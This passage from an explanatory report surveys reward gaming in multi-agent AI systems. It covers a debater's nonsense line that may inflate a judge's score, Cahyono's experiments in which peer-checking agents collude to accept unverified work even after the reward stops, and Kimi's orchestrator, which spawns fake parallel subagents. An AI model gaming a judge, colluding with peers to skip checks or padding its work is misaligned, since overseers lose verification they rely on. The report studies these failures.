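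One of their examples of successful training suggests that some gaming remained. Two trained debaters had to work out how many rows of five stars are on a flag with 76 stars, if three rows have eight stars, two have six and the rest have five. Both correctly answered 8. The first set out each step clearly and scored 0.224. The second gave similar working, followed by the line "Reward reasoning validates as concise completion computation completion", and scored 0.903. A single example cannot show that the line raised the score, but rescoring the answer without it would be an easy test.

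### Approval that outlasts its reward

Agents in a team can also learn to approve one another's work without any change to their weights. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, studied pairs of agents that checked each other's work. Each agent tested a Python function and reported whether it had a bug. Its partner was allowed to accept the report only after receiving the complete test log. The logs ran to at least 2,000 characters and messages could hold only 200, so following the rule meant rejecting every report.

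The reward, however, encouraged agents to accept their partners' work. An agent earned ten points for each verdict that correctly reflected whether its partner had done the task properly. Most work was sound, so accepting it usually earned the points. After several rejections, pairs began to accept summaries instead of logs. Some discussed this openly, and one agent proposed, "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable".

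Cahyono saved 15 such histories for each of three models, at the point where both agents had accepted each other's unverified work twice. He then resumed each history with one thing changed. The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
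| Reward stops and agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained ten-point penalty for accepting | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward did not collude, so the reward started the collusion, but it often continued after the reward stopped. Replacing one agent ended mutual approval only because the newcomer followed the rule. The agent that stayed still accepted unverified work in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts. If the reward continued, the newcomer often learned to accept unverified work too. Even when the newcomer was a different model, this happened in 69 of 90 runs.

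The agents learned all of this in context. The "reward" was text in the conversation, and the agents' weights never changed, which is why wiping their memories worked, although deleting only part of the memory usually didn't. If a team had learned the same habit through reinforcement learning, clearing the conversation would not change the weights.

"Collusion" is also a strong word for what these agents did. They broke a rule by accepting a partner's work without a full log, but that is different from approving work they knew was bad, and their reward depended on judging the work correctly. When Cahyono lifted the message limit and planted faulty work, agents with a history of collusion accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases. They had lowered their standard of evidence because the required evidence never arrived, and they went back to the higher standard once the evidence did.

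The rates may overstate how persistent the habit is in general, because Cahyono used only pairs that had begun to collude within ten episodes. The experiments also cover only one game. Still, they suggest that a team that carries its history from one job to the next can keep approving unchecked work after it no longer has a reason to.

### Trained orchestrators in use

In deployed systems, an orchestrator model often splits up a job, hands the parts to subagents and assembles the results. In Zhang's survey, which runs to May 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi is the only deployed system whose developer discloses training the orchestrator by reinforcement learning.

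According to Kimi's launch post for K2.5, only the orchestrator learns during this training. The subagents are frozen, so they receive no reward and cannot learn to please the orchestrator, whatever habits they bring from earlier training. Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]* describes the same arrangement for the next version as "Freeze the Players, Train Only the Coach" and gives clear accountability and stable training as the reasons. Freezing the subagents leaves only one learner, so the reward does not have to be divided. Kimi's *Agent Swarm*, a later help page that offers the system with the K3 model, names the same training method but does not discuss the subagents' weights.

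The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

reward = λ₁ × (reward for starting subagents) + λ₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + (quality of the final result)

The first part is there because an untrained orchestrator tends to do everything in sequence with a single agent. But rewarding it for starting subagents lets it cheat by starting many without dividing the work meaningfully, which Moonshot discloses does happen. The second part is supposed to prevent this by rewarding only finished subtasks. However, a pointless subtask can be easy to finish, so an orchestrator could still earn both rewards by handing out trivial work. The stronger protection is that λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, which leaves only the reward for the final result.

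Moonshot also measures the time a job takes in "critical steps", which count the orchestrator's steps and those of the slowest subagent at each stage. If the orchestrator takes one step and three subagents take ten, six and four, the stage counts as 11. Under this formula, adding a fourth subagent that spends three steps on nothing useful would leave the total at 11. The extra subagent is therefore neither rewarded nor penalized, although Zhang describes the measure as penalizing fake parallel work.

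Whether the orchestrator can gain by persuasion depends on how the final result is assessed. In training K2.5, Moonshot generally used rule-based checks for tasks with verifiable answers and model judges for more open-ended ones. An orchestrator rewarded by a model judge would have the same incentive to mislead it as any other generator, and could pass on a subagent's false claim if the judge tended to accept it. Moonshot's accounts of the swarm describe fake parallel work, without saying how common it was, but report no cases of an orchestrator misleading a judge.

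Zhang's survey names other forms of gaming that a system like this might face, such as padding messages to get a higher score from a judge and making needless tool calls when each successful call earns a reward. It also warns that a verifier from the same model family as the generator can drift along with the generator until the verifier's scores carry no information. Most remedies Zhang found detect that drift but do not prevent it.

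The research experiments also run for far fewer steps than the deployed systems. Most of the studies in Zhang's survey train on tasks of 10 to 100 steps, and Park's teams had eight turns. Moonshot reports up to 1,500 coordinated steps for K2.5 and 4,000 for K2.6. With a shared reward, it would be much harder over that many steps to tell which subagent had done the work and which had only made it look finished.
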